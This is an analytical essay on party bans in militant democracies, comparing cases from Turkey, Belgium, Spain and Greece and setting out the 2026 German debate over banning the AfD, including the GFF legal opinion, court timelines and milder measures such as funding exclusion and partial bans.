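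O'Donohue and Tecimer argue that the attempt to ban the AKP backfired by convincing the party that it had to tame the judges and giving it an argument to use with voters. In 2010, 58% of voters approved constitutional changes that increased the elected government's influence over judicial appointments. After years of conflict with the courts, the AKP had reasons to want this anyway, so the case may have sped up the change rather than caused it. In the model's terms, Turkey acted at the late date but did not get the ban, so it suffered much of the harm of acting without reducing the risk.

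Belgium never formally banned Vlaams Blok, a far-right Flemish nationalist party, but in November 2004 the country's highest court upheld convictions of three associations linked to it for breaking the law against racism. The party dissolved itself within days and carried on as Vlaams Belang. *Prescribing Democracy* (2014), a comparative study of party bans, counts this as a ban in effect. The party's survival is not surprising, since nothing stopped its leaders and members from moving to the new party together, and a ban that removes only a party's name has an *f* close to zero.

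Some bans lapse because the state lets a successor operate. The Communist Party of Greece, for instance, took part in public life for decades through a front organisation, the United Democratic Left, as *Democratisation and the Illegalisation of Political Parties in Europe* points out.

Spain enforced its ban on Batasuna more strictly. Bourne notes in *Party Bans as an Instrument of Militant Democracy* that the party and its successors remained banned for around a decade, until the state failed to stop two new parties of the Basque nationalist left. In October 2011 ETA announced the end of its armed campaign. Supporters of the ban can argue that it deprived ETA of its political wing. Britain, by contrast, legalised Sinn Féin in Northern Ireland in 1974, while the IRA was still killing people. The government hoped that the party would draw the IRA away from violence, as Bourne explains in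 Roskilde University's *A party ban is democracy's weapon of last resort*. That conflict also ended, but more than twenty years later. The two cases do not show which policy works better, because the conflicts differed in too many other ways.

### What comparative research can show

The ideal experiment would ban a party in some places but not in otherwise identical ones. Spain's ban on Batasuna in the Basque Country came fairly close. The party was kept out of local elections in every Basque municipality in 2003 but only in some in 2007, and it could stand everywhere again in 2011. Arenas (2021), in *Party Bans*, found that the party did worse that year where the ban had lasted longer.

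Arenas could see part of the effect while the ban was still in force, because Batasuna asked its supporters to spoil their ballots in protest and he could count how many did. He concludes that voters got to know other parties and that some voters changed their allegiance. This result is encouraging for militant democracy, but it also means that a government could use bans to weaken ordinary rivals.

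The study compares longer bans with shorter ones, so it does not measure the effect of a ban compared with no ban. The municipalities may also have differed in ways that affected both the length of the ban and the later vote. Batasuna was a regional party tied to an armed group, so its ban is a poor guide to the effects of banning a large national party that competes peacefully.

Kao and Weigand's *The After Party* studied a much larger set of cases, 1,357 party bans in 120 countries since 1900, and found something different. In mature democracies, a ban had no effect on the vote share of the banned party's political camp, including successors and similar parties. Autocrats, who can enforce bans more ruthlessly, diverted about half of the camp's vote. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that had a ban to the change over the same period in places that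 didn't.

They offer three explanations, which the German and Belgian cases illustrate. Many bans are incomplete, so the party comes back. The banned party's voters choose similar parties. Other parties change their programmes to attract those voters, as happened in Lower Saxony. They find that a ban makes the banned camp more likely to enter government.

The result should worry anyone who hopes a ban will get rid of a movement. It is weaker evidence about whether a ban reduces the danger to democracy, which is what the courts care about. If a banned party's voters move to a party that shares its views on immigration but accepts elections and independent courts, Kao and Weigand's data would show no effect, even though the ban did what its supporters wanted.

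Governments also do not choose their targets at random. They ban only some extremist groups, as Zeller points out for the German far right in *Why democracies ban extremist organisations*. If they tend to ban groups that are about to grow, a ban will look useless even when it keeps the party's camp from growing. If they wait until a party is in decline, as with the KPD, the ban will look more effective than it was. Difference-in-differences accounts for lasting differences between countries, but not for a government's ability to anticipate a rise or fall.

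Data from many countries are also hard to combine, because "party ban" can mean very different things. Latin American states have banned hundreds of parties since 1990, but in *The Consequences of Proscribing Political Parties in Latin America since 1990*, Kouba stresses how much their practice differs from Europe's. An average across such different bans may not describe any of them well.

*Prescribing Democracy* (2015), a later and narrower version of the comparative study, surveyed bans in Europe between 1945 and 2014 and then compared Spain, Germany and Turkey in detail. It found that banning an important party led more voters to switch parties and reduced the number of significant parties. With only three countries, it is hard to separate the effects of the bans from those of other events, such as Turkey's military interventions or West Germany's economic boom.

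The basic obstacle is that nobody can observe the same country both with and without a ban. Arenas comes closest to overcoming it, but only for one party in one region. No study provides a value of *f* that a German court could use today.

### Who decides who the enemies are?

In *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman argue that somebody has to decide who counts as an enemy of democracy before the state can act, and that this decision is ultimately arbitrary. It determines who may take part in democratic politics, so it cannot itself be made through a democratic process in which everyone takes part. Better data would not answer this objection, and legal definitions do not either, because somebody has to write and apply them. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman fear that this power will do more harm to democracy than the people it is supposed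 to stop.

The KPD case gives this fear some support. Hogan reports that several judges of the Constitutional Court thought the application for a ban was premature and let the case drag on. The government, which had filed the application, then put pressure on the court by looking into ways to restructure its jurisdiction. The judges decided the case only once they were convinced that the government would not give up.

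In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), Alexander Kirshner defends militant democracy but accepts much of the worry. He holds that anti-democrats, like everyone else, have a legitimate interest in taking part in politics, and that excluding them always does some moral harm. The state may therefore step in only to protect other people's ability to participate, and it should aim to let those it has excluded return. This makes the decision less arbitrary, because it depends on what a group does to others rather than on whether its ideas are acceptable. The German rule on an "atmosphere of fear" fits his approach well. His approach has more difficulty with a peaceful party that intends to restrict other people's rights only after it has won, since by then it may be too late to protect them.

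Bastiaan Rijpkema, who co-wrote *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*, tries to derive a criterion from democracy itself. In *Militant Democracy* (2018), he argues that democracy is distinguished by its ability to correct its own mistakes. Voters can reverse almost any decision at a later election, but not a decision to abolish elections, free speech or competition between parties. He concludes that a democracy may ban a party that would take away this ability but must tolerate all others, however unpleasant. This criterion is narrower than the free democratic basic order, which also protects human dignity.

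Rijpkema's answer works well for a party that openly wants a one-party state. Hogan describes harder cases, such as a party whose electoral reforms would make voting difficult for certain groups, or one that would cut funding for institutions that a minority depends on. Elections would continue, and people could reasonably disagree about whether voters could still correct the mistake. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman would repeat their objection that someone has to decide.

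Hogan thinks a test of risk makes party bans less arbitrary, but not free of arbitrariness. Under the 1956 rule, judges only had to find that a party's programme was sufficiently hostile to the basic order, and they could not tell from the programme how much hostility was enough. If judges must also show that the party could succeed, they need facts about its members, money and votes, which the party can dispute. This is an improvement, and it would have protected the NPD even from judges who detested it. But judges must still decide how much risk justifies a ban, and the facts do not settle that.

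Refusing to ban any party is also a choice to let a party abolish democracy if it wins, and those who would lose their rights under that party could fairly call this choice arbitrary too. The objection is more convincing as a warning about who holds the power to ban. An independent court applying a narrow definition is much less likely to misuse that power than a government that wants to get rid of a rival. Hogan therefore defends the low German threshold only because German judges are well protected from political pressure, and prefers the stricter Strasbourg test for countries where judges lack that protection.

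## When the party is already large: the dispute over the AfD

The NPD escaped a ban because it was weak. Few people doubt that the Alternative for Germany (AfD) could succeed, and some who want to ban it fear the state has already waited too long.

Calls for a ban grew in early 2024, after the newsroom Correctiv reported on a meeting in Potsdam the previous November. AfD politicians, wealthy businesspeople and right-wing extremists had discussed pressing people to leave Germany, including German citizens with a migration background. In the following weeks, 3.6 million people joined more than 1,300 protests, according to Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*. But the party kept growing. DW's *German lawyers* (2026) reported that by June 2026 it was the most popular party in the country, with up to 29% in some national polls.

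### Three votes short in Saxony-Anhalt

On 6 September 2026 the AfD won 43.8% of the vote in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt. The Christian Democrats (CDU), whose premier was seeking to stay in office, came second with 17.2% (Thüringer Allgemeine's *Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026)).

The result gave the AfD 39 of the state parliament's 83 seats, the same number as the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens and Left combined. The other five belong to the BSW, a party Sahra Wagenknecht founded after leaving the Left.

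The AfD's candidate for premier, Ulrich Siegmund, wants the parliament to elect him on 8 December 2026. He would be the party's first head of a state government. Knauth (2026), in *Ulrich Siegmund News*, reports that as of 20 November he was three votes short of the 42 needed in the first two ballots. The BSW planned to abstain, and 14 of the 15 Christian Democrats intended to leave the room. If everyone does as announced, he will not get a majority, but the ballot is secret. The BSW and the AfD had also been discussing policies that an AfD minority government could carry out.

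The potentiality requirement is easy to meet here because, unlike the NPD in 2017, the AfD sits in the Bundestag and most state parliaments, and has a stable organisation and enough money. In *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte zu den Aussichten eines Parteiverbotsverfahrens*, Christoph Möllers, a law professor who represented the Bundesrat in the NPD case, considers the requirement clearly met. The AfD is also less isolated than the NPD was. In Saxony-Anhalt, deputies from other parties helped elect an AfD politician as president of the state parliament, which angered leading Social Democrats (Pforzheimer Zeitung's *SPD-Forderung an Innenministerkonferenz* (2026)).

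The Strasbourg test would be harder to satisfy. The AfD has less support than Refah had, and it would probably need an ally to govern the country. A state premier controls the police and schools of one state but cannot abolish German democracy. The AfD's lawyers could therefore argue that the danger is real but not yet imminent. This argument would weaken if another party agreed to govern with the AfD nationally.

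### The intelligence service and its classification

Much of the public argument has been about a different legal question, whether the domestic intelligence service may call the AfD extremist. The service had already classified the party as a "suspected case", and in May 2025 it classified the federal party as "confirmed right-wing extremist".

The AfD has been suing the service since 2019, and it challenged the new classification too. On 26 February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne largely granted its request for urgent relief. Until the court decides the main case, the service may not classify or treat the party as confirmed right-wing extremist, or announce such a classification (Junge Welt's *AfD gewinnt in Eilverfahren um Einstufung als »rechtsextrem«* (2026)). The judges barred the classification of the whole party even though they were sufficiently certain that there are efforts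 within the AfD against the free democratic basic order. The service could appeal to the higher administrative court in Münster.

The order concerns only the federal party. Saxony-Anhalt's intelligence office has classified the AfD's branch there as confirmed right-wing extremist since 2023. In Brandenburg, the state government cited a similar classification when it banned AfD advertising from schools in August 2026. In June 2026, a court in Munich ruled that the intelligence services may investigate the party's Bavarian branch (dpa's *Far-right AfD can be probed in Bavaria over extremism, court rules* (2026)).

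Möllers warns against drawing conclusions from these rulings about whether the Constitutional Court would ban the AfD, because administrative courts have a different task and apply different standards. Even if the classification is lawful, the conditions for a ban may not be met, and a ban could still succeed despite the Cologne order.

The service's evidence might still be useful in a ban case. Hanschmann and Lemken, in *Parteiverbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*, point out that the service's leaked report deliberately follows the first condition for a ban by examining whether the party's basic tendency is against human dignity, democracy or the rule of law. But Möllers did not think the service's material was enough for a ban. According to a leaflet by the AfD (2025), Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt also had doubts, saying that the report lacked essential elements for a ban, such as attacks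 on democracy or the rule of law. If that is what he meant, the objection is weaker than it sounds, because a party that works to abolish human dignity meets the condition on aims even if it never attacks the courts or parliament.

### A new collection of evidence

On 25 June 2026 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil-rights organisation, published a legal opinion of about 1,500 pages on whether the AfD is unconstitutional. The opinion concluded that an application to ban the party would very probably succeed.

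Four lawyers, a sociologist, an ethnologist, a data analyst and a research specialist wrote the opinion over 13 months. Bijan Moini, legal director of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, led the project. They used only public sources, including about 2.9 million social media posts and more than 130,000 parliamentary documents and press releases. According to the organisation's *Nach einem Jahr Prüfung ist unser Gutachten fertig*, more than 20,000 private donors paid for the work.

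The AfD's co-leader Alice Weidel dismissed the opinion because it used an AI system, Claude Opus, to analyse some of the statements. DW notes that, according to the opinion, a human checked the results. The sources are public, so critics can check the quotations themselves. This matters because Möllers, whom the GFF commissioned to review the opinion, assumed the quotations were accurate and assessed only the legal argument.

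The opinion finds that the AfD seeks to undermine the basic order in five fields. Four concern the human dignity of particular groups: Germans with a migration background, Muslims, people seeking asylum, and sexual and gender minorities. The fifth is the suppression of political opponents, which would violate the principle of democracy. The opinion finds too little evidence in several other fields to conclude, for example, that the party's antisemitism or its hostility to disabled people meets the standard for a ban, or that the party seeks to abolish parliamentary democracy.

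The authors devote more than 800 pages to applying the standard of human dignity to the party's aims and conduct, and eight to potentiality, which shows that they expected the dispute to be about human dignity.

### What does the AfD want, and who speaks for it?

The NPD made the court's task fairly easy, because its programme and leaders openly called for an ethnically defined state. Möllers sees nothing thoroughly anti-constitutional in the AfD's federal programme. An applicant would therefore have to establish the party's aims from speeches, posts and motions in parliament, and show that these statements represent the whole party.

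The applicant would also have to show that these aims violate human dignity. Many forms of discrimination breach only the Basic Law's ordinary rules on equality, which, unlike human dignity, are not part of the free democratic basic order. The GFF therefore requires that the unequal treatment be based on a characteristic such as origin or religion, cause especially serious harm, and be arbitrary. Möllers thinks the arbitrariness requirement adds little, because any unequal treatment that nobody can justify is arbitrary. In practice, almost everything depends on how serious the harm is.

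He draws this line more strictly than the GFF does. Its findings on Muslims and on sexual minorities seem less clear to him, and he wants both re-examined under a stricter standard. He thinks some of what the GFF counts as hostility to sexual minorities is disapproval that the constitution allows a party to express.

The proposals on asylum show how much depends on who made them:

- Leading politicians at every level of the party have called for mass deportations without individual examination. Möllers has no difficulty attributing this demand to the party, and he regards it as incompatible with human dignity.
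- The party wants to cut benefits for asylum seekers to "bread, bed, soap". Its 2025 federal election programme and several motions in the Bundestag contain such cuts, so he attributes this demand to the party as well.
- Some politicians want to teach refugee children in separate classes, or to bar people with a certain residence status from public events. Only one state branch made each demand, which Möllers considers too little to attribute to the whole party. He also doubts that either measure would violate human dignity.

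The AfD's programme does not call for the prosecution of political opponents, but the opinion lists more than 200 statements that call for prosecuting politicians from other parties. The statements name 22 of these politicians. Weidel, for example, promised in 2019 to "personally ensure that Angela Merkel ultimately ends up in court". A politician may demand the prosecution of a rival who has committed a crime, but the GFF objects that the AfD wants to punish its opponents for lawful political decisions, such as those on migration or the pandemic.

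Two hundred statements are very few among three million items, so the argument depends on who made them and how the party reacted. The speakers include the party's federal chairs and twelve chairs or deputy chairs of state branches, and the party disciplined nobody. The opinion also describes 50 cases in which supporters threatened individuals with violence, deportation or other sanctions. Möllers thinks 50 cases would be too few by themselves, but he finds it striking that no party official distanced themselves from any of them. He has no serious doubts about this finding.

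The Cologne court's order depended on a similar distinction between hostile efforts within the party and the character of the party as a whole. Möllers notes that even a democratic party has some members who attack the constitution, and that a hostile party says many harmless things. A court therefore needs a representative picture of the party, which a collection of the worst quotations does not provide. The GFF says that earlier collections had no strict rules for what to include, and that the intelligence service's report left out parliamentary documents and the state branches.

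Two open questions of law could also affect the outcome. One concerns Article 21(2), which refers to a party's aims "or" the behaviour of its adherents. The Constitutional Court has treated the reference to adherents as a rule on attribution, while the GFF treats it as an independent ground for a ban. Möllers finds the GFF's reading convincing and expects it to make little practical difference. But the GFF's finding on sexual minorities depends on that reading, because the GFF found too few concrete demands to establish an aim and relied instead on the very large number of degrading remarks.

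The other question is how to read an ambiguous statement. In free-speech cases, the court's First Senate requires judges to consider whether a remark has a lawful meaning before they penalise it. Möllers observes that the Second Senate, which decides on party bans, has never applied this rule to one. The Federal Administrative Court, however, has applied it to bans on associations. The AfD would have good reason to ask for the same treatment, since its programme is much more cautious than the speeches of some of its members.

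Möllers concludes that the opinion's results are quite defensible and that it provides the strongest evidence so far against the party, but he does not predict a ban. The criminal law specialists Elisa Hoven and Marco Vöhringer and their colleague Frauke Rostalski attacked the opinion in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. A reply on Verfassungsblog (2026) accepts that some of the opinion's arguments deserve criticism but rejects most of these critics' objections.

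### Whether to apply

Even a government sure of winning would not have to apply for a ban. According to Möllers, the general view is that the bodies entitled to apply may, and indeed should, decide whether to do so on political grounds. The dispute is therefore about what a ban would achieve as well as whether the court would grant it.

Those who want an application argue that the evidence is now sufficient and that time is short. In August 2026 at least 1,051 lawyers demanded one "without delay" in an open letter, arguing that the AfD's policies violate human dignity and democracy. ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) summed up their message as a call to act before it is too late. In a letter of 20 July, the lawyers' association RAV (2026) said that the GFF's opinion had refuted the objection that evidence is lacking. The RAV had helped to raise money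 for the opinion, so it is not a neutral judge of this.

Eva Högl, Bremen's Social Democratic interior senator, wants the Bundesrat to apply for a ban on the AfD (*Högl will AfD-Verbotsantrag über Bundesrat stellen* (2026)). In the Bundestag, members of five parties, including one Christian Democrat, want the Constitutional Court to examine the AfD (SSW's *Juristisches Gutachten hält Gesamtpartei der AfD für verfassungswidrig*). They proposed an application in the previous parliament, where only 124 of the 733 members supported the idea, but the early election of 2025 came before a vote.

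Opponents of a ban give several reasons, some better than others. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, calls a ban politically most unwise and says it has no chance (ntv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026)), a much more pessimistic assessment than Möllers's. Chancellor Friedrich Merz is also sceptical because he considers the legal hurdles "very, very high", but he has not ruled out action against the party's most extreme wing.

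Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, wants to defeat the AfD politically rather than ban it. He warns that proceedings could take years and still fail, as they did against the NPD. The comparison is only partly apt, because the court found the NPD too weak to ban, which is not true of the AfD. Rhein is right that proceedings could take years, but that is also a reason to start early.

Rostalski, who is also a member of the German Ethics Council, has a more basic objection. She thinks that excluding a competitor instead of answering its arguments could damage people's trust in the state, and that concerns about migration, the economy and public safety would remain after a ban. In terms of the simple model, she argues that a ban would do a lot of harm and that *f*, the share of the danger it would remove, is low. Markus Söder, the Bavarian premier, warns that a ban might turn the AfD into a martyr,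 in which case *f* could even be negative.

The comparative research gives these doubts some support. But supporters of a ban could accept everything Rostalski says about migration and still want to remove an organisation they believe would persecute its opponents.

The AfD denies that it opposes the basic order. Its leaflet says that other parties want a ban because they cannot beat it in argument, and that they are ignoring more than ten million voters. The number of voters shows how much political freedom a ban would take away, but it does not affect whether the party's aims are constitutional.

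Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, took a middle position two days after the Saxony-Anhalt election. He proposed that the federal and state governments set up a joint working group with intelligence officials, constitutional lawyers and other experts. He said the group should examine every possible legal response with an open mind, and that a ban could only be the last resort. Bremen's mayor Andreas Bovenschulte, a Social Democrat, supported the proposal, but Rhein rejected it.

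The proposal gained support as the vote on Siegmund approached. At the start of December, ahead of a conference of interior ministers, Social Democratic ministers from three states called for an examination (Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Vor Innenministerkonferenz*). Gordon Schnieder, a leading Christian Democrat in Rhineland-Palatinate, also wants a joint federal-state working group. The state premiers meet on 10 December, two days after the planned vote in Saxony-Anhalt (*Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026)).

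Christian Democrats such as Wüst and Schnieder matter because an application needs an absolute majority in the Bundesrat, 35 of 69 votes. Each state casts its votes as a bloc. When coalition partners disagree, their state usually abstains, which has the same effect as a vote against. An AfD government in Saxony-Anhalt would control only four votes, so it could not stop an application by itself.

The public is also divided. In an INSA poll of 1,000 adults in late May 2026, 47% opposed a ban, 38% supported one and 15% were undecided. The poll predates the publication of the GFF's opinion and the election in Saxony-Anhalt. The AfD polls at up to 29% nationally, so its own supporters may make up more than half of those who oppose a ban.

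### How long would it take?

Weidel expects her opponents to apply for a ban in 2027, according to Märkische Oderzeitung's *„Sie werden es probieren“: AfD-Parteichefin Alice Weidel rechnet 2027 mit Verbotsantrag*. The Constitutional Court has ruled on the merits of only three applications to ban a party, and the time they took varied widely. The table applies each of those durations to an application made in June 2027.

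| Earlier case | From application to ruling | Ruling on the AfD at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist Reich Party, 1951–1952 | 11 months | May 2028 |
| NPD, 2013–2017 | 37 months | July 2030 |
| KPD, 1951–1956 | 57 months | March 2032 |

The next regular federal election is due in early 2029, so a new case would end before it only if it moved as quickly as the fastest of these cases. At the pace of the NPD case, the state would have had to apply for a ban by about January 2026 to get a ruling in time. If it applies in June 2027, the judges will have about 20 months to rule before the election.

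An application to ban the AfD may not reach the court until after 2027. The Bundesrat took a year to prepare its application against the NPD after deciding to file one. If a working group studied the question throughout 2027 and preparation again took a year, the application would reach the court at the end of 2028. If the court then took as long as it did with the NPD, it would rule in January 2032.

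An AfD case could move faster than the NPD's for several reasons. The court rewrote its standards in 2017 and would not have to do so again. It could deal with potentiality quickly. The GFF has also already collected and sorted a large amount of evidence from public sources, so this evidence does not depend on informants, who were the problem that ended the first NPD case.

But the intelligence services also monitor the AfD, so the applicants would have to withdraw any informants from its leadership and prove they had done so. The AfD is much larger than the NPD and has 16 state branches, and the judges would have to decide how far each branch's statements represent the whole party. Its lawyers could dispute the meaning of thousands of statements. The judges would also face questions the NPD case did not settle.

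New evidence may emerge while the case is pending. So far the AfD has held hardly any office in which it could show how it treats democratic rules. Möllers knows of one example, from September 2024, when an AfD deputy presided over the opening session of Thuringia's parliament as its oldest member and obstructed the proceedings. He finds this incident especially revealing and thinks the GFF gave it too little weight.

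If Siegmund becomes premier, the judges will learn much more about how the party uses power. Abuses of power would strengthen the case for a ban, and respect for the courts and the opposition would weaken it, although the *Refah* judges gave little weight to a year of moderation in a coalition. By July 2030, his government could have had more than three and a half years to appoint sympathetic officials to the state's police and ministries, which would have to help enforce a ban.

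## Weaker measures taken earlier

A government with too little evidence for a ban can take a milder measure and keep watching the party. In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, an early ban did 5 units of harm for a benefit of 1.8. Suppose a milder measure removes a tenth of the risk instead of nine tenths. Its benefit at the early date is 0.1 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.2, so it is worth taking if it does less than 0.2 units of harm, a twenty-fifth of what the ban would do. A milder measure can therefore be justified even when a ban isn't, but it must do very little harm if the danger is remote.

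German law has five measures, listed here in rough order of severity:

| Measure | What the state must show | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Factual indications of efforts against the basic order | Intelligence service, subject to the administrative courts | The service stops, or a court forbids it |
| Exclusion from state funding | Aims against the basic order and planned work towards them | Constitutional Court | After six years, unless the court extends it |
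| Forfeiture of rights (Article 18) | That a person abuses basic rights to fight the basic order and is dangerous | Constitutional Court | On a date the court sets, or when it lifts the forfeiture |
| Ban on part of a party | Probably the same as for a full ban | Constitutional Court | No time limit |
| Full ban | Aims, planned work and potentiality | Constitutional Court | No time limit |

Each of the last four needs the votes of six of the eight judges in the responsible Senate.

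### Observation

The domestic intelligence service can start observing a party without asking the Constitutional Court. Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen in der parlamentarischen Rechtsprechung* (2025), a bulletin from a state parliament's research service, describes three stages at the federal level. A party begins as a test case, and the service collects only public material on it. If the party becomes a suspected case, the service can also use informants. The final stage is a confirmed extremist case.

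In 2024 the higher administrative court in Münster upheld the AfD's status as a suspected case. It held that evidence may be enough even if it reflects only part of what a party wants, says and does, and that many harmless statements do not cancel it out (the judgment is available from Justiz NRW, the state judiciary's website). This standard is much lower than the one for a ban, which requires a picture of the whole party.

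The judges added that observation, besides preparing for harsher measures, lets the state learn how hostile groups are developing before they become a danger. Watching a party does little to reduce the risk directly, but it can lead to an earlier *E*, the date when there is first enough evidence for a ban.

Observation is also the easiest measure to reverse. The AfD complains in its leaflet that the service no longer observes the Left party as a whole, which at least shows that the service sometimes cuts back its observation. A party can also sue, as the AfD did. It lost in Münster, and the Federal Administrative Court refused a further appeal in May 2025. In August it took the case to the Constitutional Court, its last resort within Germany, according to LaPresse's *Germany AfD appeals classification as far right extremist party* (2025).

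### Cutting off state funding

When the Federal Constitutional Court refused to ban the NPD in January 2017, it said that parliament was free to introduce sanctions short of a ban. Four days later, in *Nach der Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts im NPD-Verbotsverfahren* (2017), former federal justice minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger urged all democrats to look more closely at this option. Parliament amended the Basic Law that July.

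The new Article 21(3) denies state funding to parties that are "oriented towards" undermining or abolishing the free democratic basic order, or towards endangering the existence of the state. These parties and their donors also lose their tax benefits. In 2019 the Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the federal government jointly asked the court to apply the article to the NPD, which renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland") while the case was pending. On 23 January 2024 the judges unanimously excluded the party from state funding for six years.

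The case depended on a small difference in wording. Article 21(2), on bans, applies to parties that seek (*darauf ausgehen*) to abolish the basic order, and in 2017 the judges had read the potentiality requirement into that phrase. The drafters of Article 21(3) instead wrote *darauf ausgerichtet* ("oriented towards"). The court's English summary, *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), describes the conditions for the two measures as largely the same, except that for a funding exclusion "it is irrelevant in this respect whether the party could potentially succeed".

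Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Ausschluss der Partei Die Heimat (vormals NPD) von der Parteienfinanzierung* (2024) explains that parliament wrote the new article in response to the 2017 judgment, so that the state could refuse money to a party because of its aims alone. The judges therefore concluded that the state can do this without indications that the party might succeed and without a concrete danger.

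A party must still do more than profess its aims. The judges required planned and qualified action against the basic order, and they found it in Die Heimat even though the party had become very small. It had 3,199 members at the end of 2020, won 0.1% of the vote in the 2021 federal election and had no seats in any state parliament. But it still held conferences and training events, recruited on social media and kept in contact with extremists at home and abroad. Its leaders wanted to turn it from an election party into a "patriotic NGO", and the judges concluded that the party was adapting to failure rather than changing its aims.

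The court counted even the party's past subsidies against it. A party qualifies for them only if it wins at least 0.5% of the vote in a federal or European election, or 1% in a state election, and the judges reasoned that no party gets that far without an organisation and serious effort. In a ban case, the party's low results would have protected it, as they did in 2017. For funding, the court has in effect returned to something like its 1956 standard, under which a party's aims and its work towards them were enough.

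The judges also had to decide whether the amendment itself was valid, because Article 79(3) puts the principle of democracy beyond the reach of any amendment. They held that this principle guarantees equal opportunities only to parties that respect democracy themselves. They added that the Basic Law allows the state to ban such parties altogether. But under the 2017 judgment the state may ban only parties that could succeed, so the power to ban does not by itself justify a lesser burden on a party that could not. The amendment's purpose is a better justification, since a democracy should not have to fund people who work for its abolition, even if they have little chance of success.

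Excluding a party from state funding is milder than banning it, but the case against Die Heimat took more than four years, longer than the case over banning the party. The judges thought that losing state money affects a party's equal chances about as seriously as a ban does, so they applied the same strict rules on informants. By the time of the judgment, Die Heimat had already lost its subsidies because of its poor election results in 2021. The judges allowed the exclusion as a precaution in case the party recovered.

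After the judgment, Markus Söder suggested using the same measure against the AfD. This would be lawful if the AfD's aims and activities meet the standard, but it would require almost as much proof as a ban. Article 21(3) drops only the potentiality condition, which the AfD easily meets, so the applicants would still face the hard questions of what the party wants and who speaks for it. They may request a funding exclusion as a fallback in a ban case, but if the judges were not convinced of the AfD's aims, they would have to reject both. A funding exclusion thus lets the state act before a party has grown enough to meet the potentiality condition, but the state must know almost as much about the party as it would for a ban.

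### Acting against individuals

Under Article 18 of the Basic Law, a person who abuses freedoms such as speech, assembly or association to fight the free democratic basic order forfeits them. The Bundestag, the federal government or a state government can apply to the Federal Constitutional Court, which decides which rights the person loses and for how long. The court can also take away the right to vote and to stand for election during that time. If the forfeiture is for more than a year, the court can lift or shorten it after two years.

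The court has received four applications under Article 18 and granted none. It rejected the first, against the Socialist Reich Party's deputy chairman Otto Ernst Remer, after eight years. In 1974 it rejected an application against Gerhard Frey, the publisher of a far-right newspaper, because the government had not shown that he would be a danger to the basic order in future. Article 18 does not mention danger, but the judges require it, much as they later required potentiality for a party ban.

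More than a million people have signed a petition for an Article 18 application against Björn Höcke, who leads the AfD in Thuringia. Such an application would at least leave the party's voters free to vote for it. But Article 18 is designed for a movement that depends on a few people, and a party with hundreds of deputies can replace a leader.

### Banning part of a party

The law on the Constitutional Court lets the judges limit a ban to a legally or organisationally independent part of a party. In a joint newspaper article in August 2026, Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the Social Democratic defence minister, proposed using this power against the AfD. They called for proceedings as soon as possible, focused on the branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. Correctiv quotes them as saying that this is legally possible, backed by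 evidence and required by the constitution. They do not expect a ban on the whole party, according to n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026).

Peter Huber, a former Constitutional Court judge and former interior minister of Thuringia, said in July that the court could examine a ban on state branches or other subdivisions of the AfD (*Ex-Verfassungsrichter hält Prüfung von AfD-Teilverbot für möglich* (2026)). He considers a ban in Thuringia conceivable because it would be less burdensome than banning the national party, which he is sceptical about. He adds that the question is unresolved and that there is no case law on it (osna.fm's *Former Constitutional Judge Sees Thuringia Potential AfD Ban*). The Christian Democrat Elisabeth Winkelmeier-Becker wants the court to examine the whole party and, where appropriate, individual branches, SSW reports.

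A partial ban would make one part of the case easier. Möllers would not attribute some demands to the AfD because only a single state branch had made them, but that objection would not apply in a case against the branch itself.

Potentiality would be harder to prove, since a state branch cannot abolish German democracy. Heußner and Pautsch suggest in *Verbot und Ausschluss von der staatlichen Finanzierung* that the AfD could gain influence through the Bundesrat, where the state governments vote. It could, but the four eastern states together have only 16 of the 69 votes, too few even to block a constitutional amendment. An applicant would do better to argue that a party can undermine the basic order within one state. The 2017 judgment accepted that a party can undermine that order by creating an atmosphere of fear in a limited region.

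Banning individual branches would also be an imprecise way to target the party's radicals. Özdemir distinguishes a "German national" AfD, which he regards as constitutional, from an ethnic-nationalist (*völkisch*) one, which he does not. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Özdemirs Idee vom AfD-Teilverbot* (2026) calls the distinction problematic. One difficulty is that the law can ban an organisation but not a political tendency within it. The party's most radical faction, the *Flügel* ("wing"), has formally dissolved, yet Heußner and Pautsch still see it as dominant in Thuringia. A ban on the four branches would deprive their moderate members of a party without affecting radicals in other branches.

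A partial ban is also not mild for the people it affects. In Saxony-Anhalt it would dissolve the party that 43.8% of voters chose in September. Voters there would lose most of what they would lose under a full ban, while the national party would keep its name, its money and its other twelve branches.

### How Strasbourg treats milder steps

The European Court of Human Rights considers whether a state could have taken a less drastic measure than banning a party. Since 2001, the Turkish constitution has allowed judges to cut a party's state aid instead of dissolving it. They did this to the AKP in 2008, but in 2009 they dissolved the much smaller DTP. In its 2016 judgment on the DTP, the European Court noted that the judges had not used the milder sanction. Any future German ban could face the same objection, because Article 21(3) of the Basic Law allows a party to be excluded from state funding.

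The European Court also demands less when a state dissolves an association rather than a party. *Vona v. Hungary* (2013) concerned the Hungarian Guard Association, which members of the far-right party Jobbik founded in 2007. Its chairman, Gábor Vona, also led Jobbik. People in the Guard movement's uniforms marched through villages with many Roma inhabitants and called for the defence of ethnic Hungarians against "Gypsy criminality". Hungarian courts dissolved the association, and the European Court unanimously found no violation.

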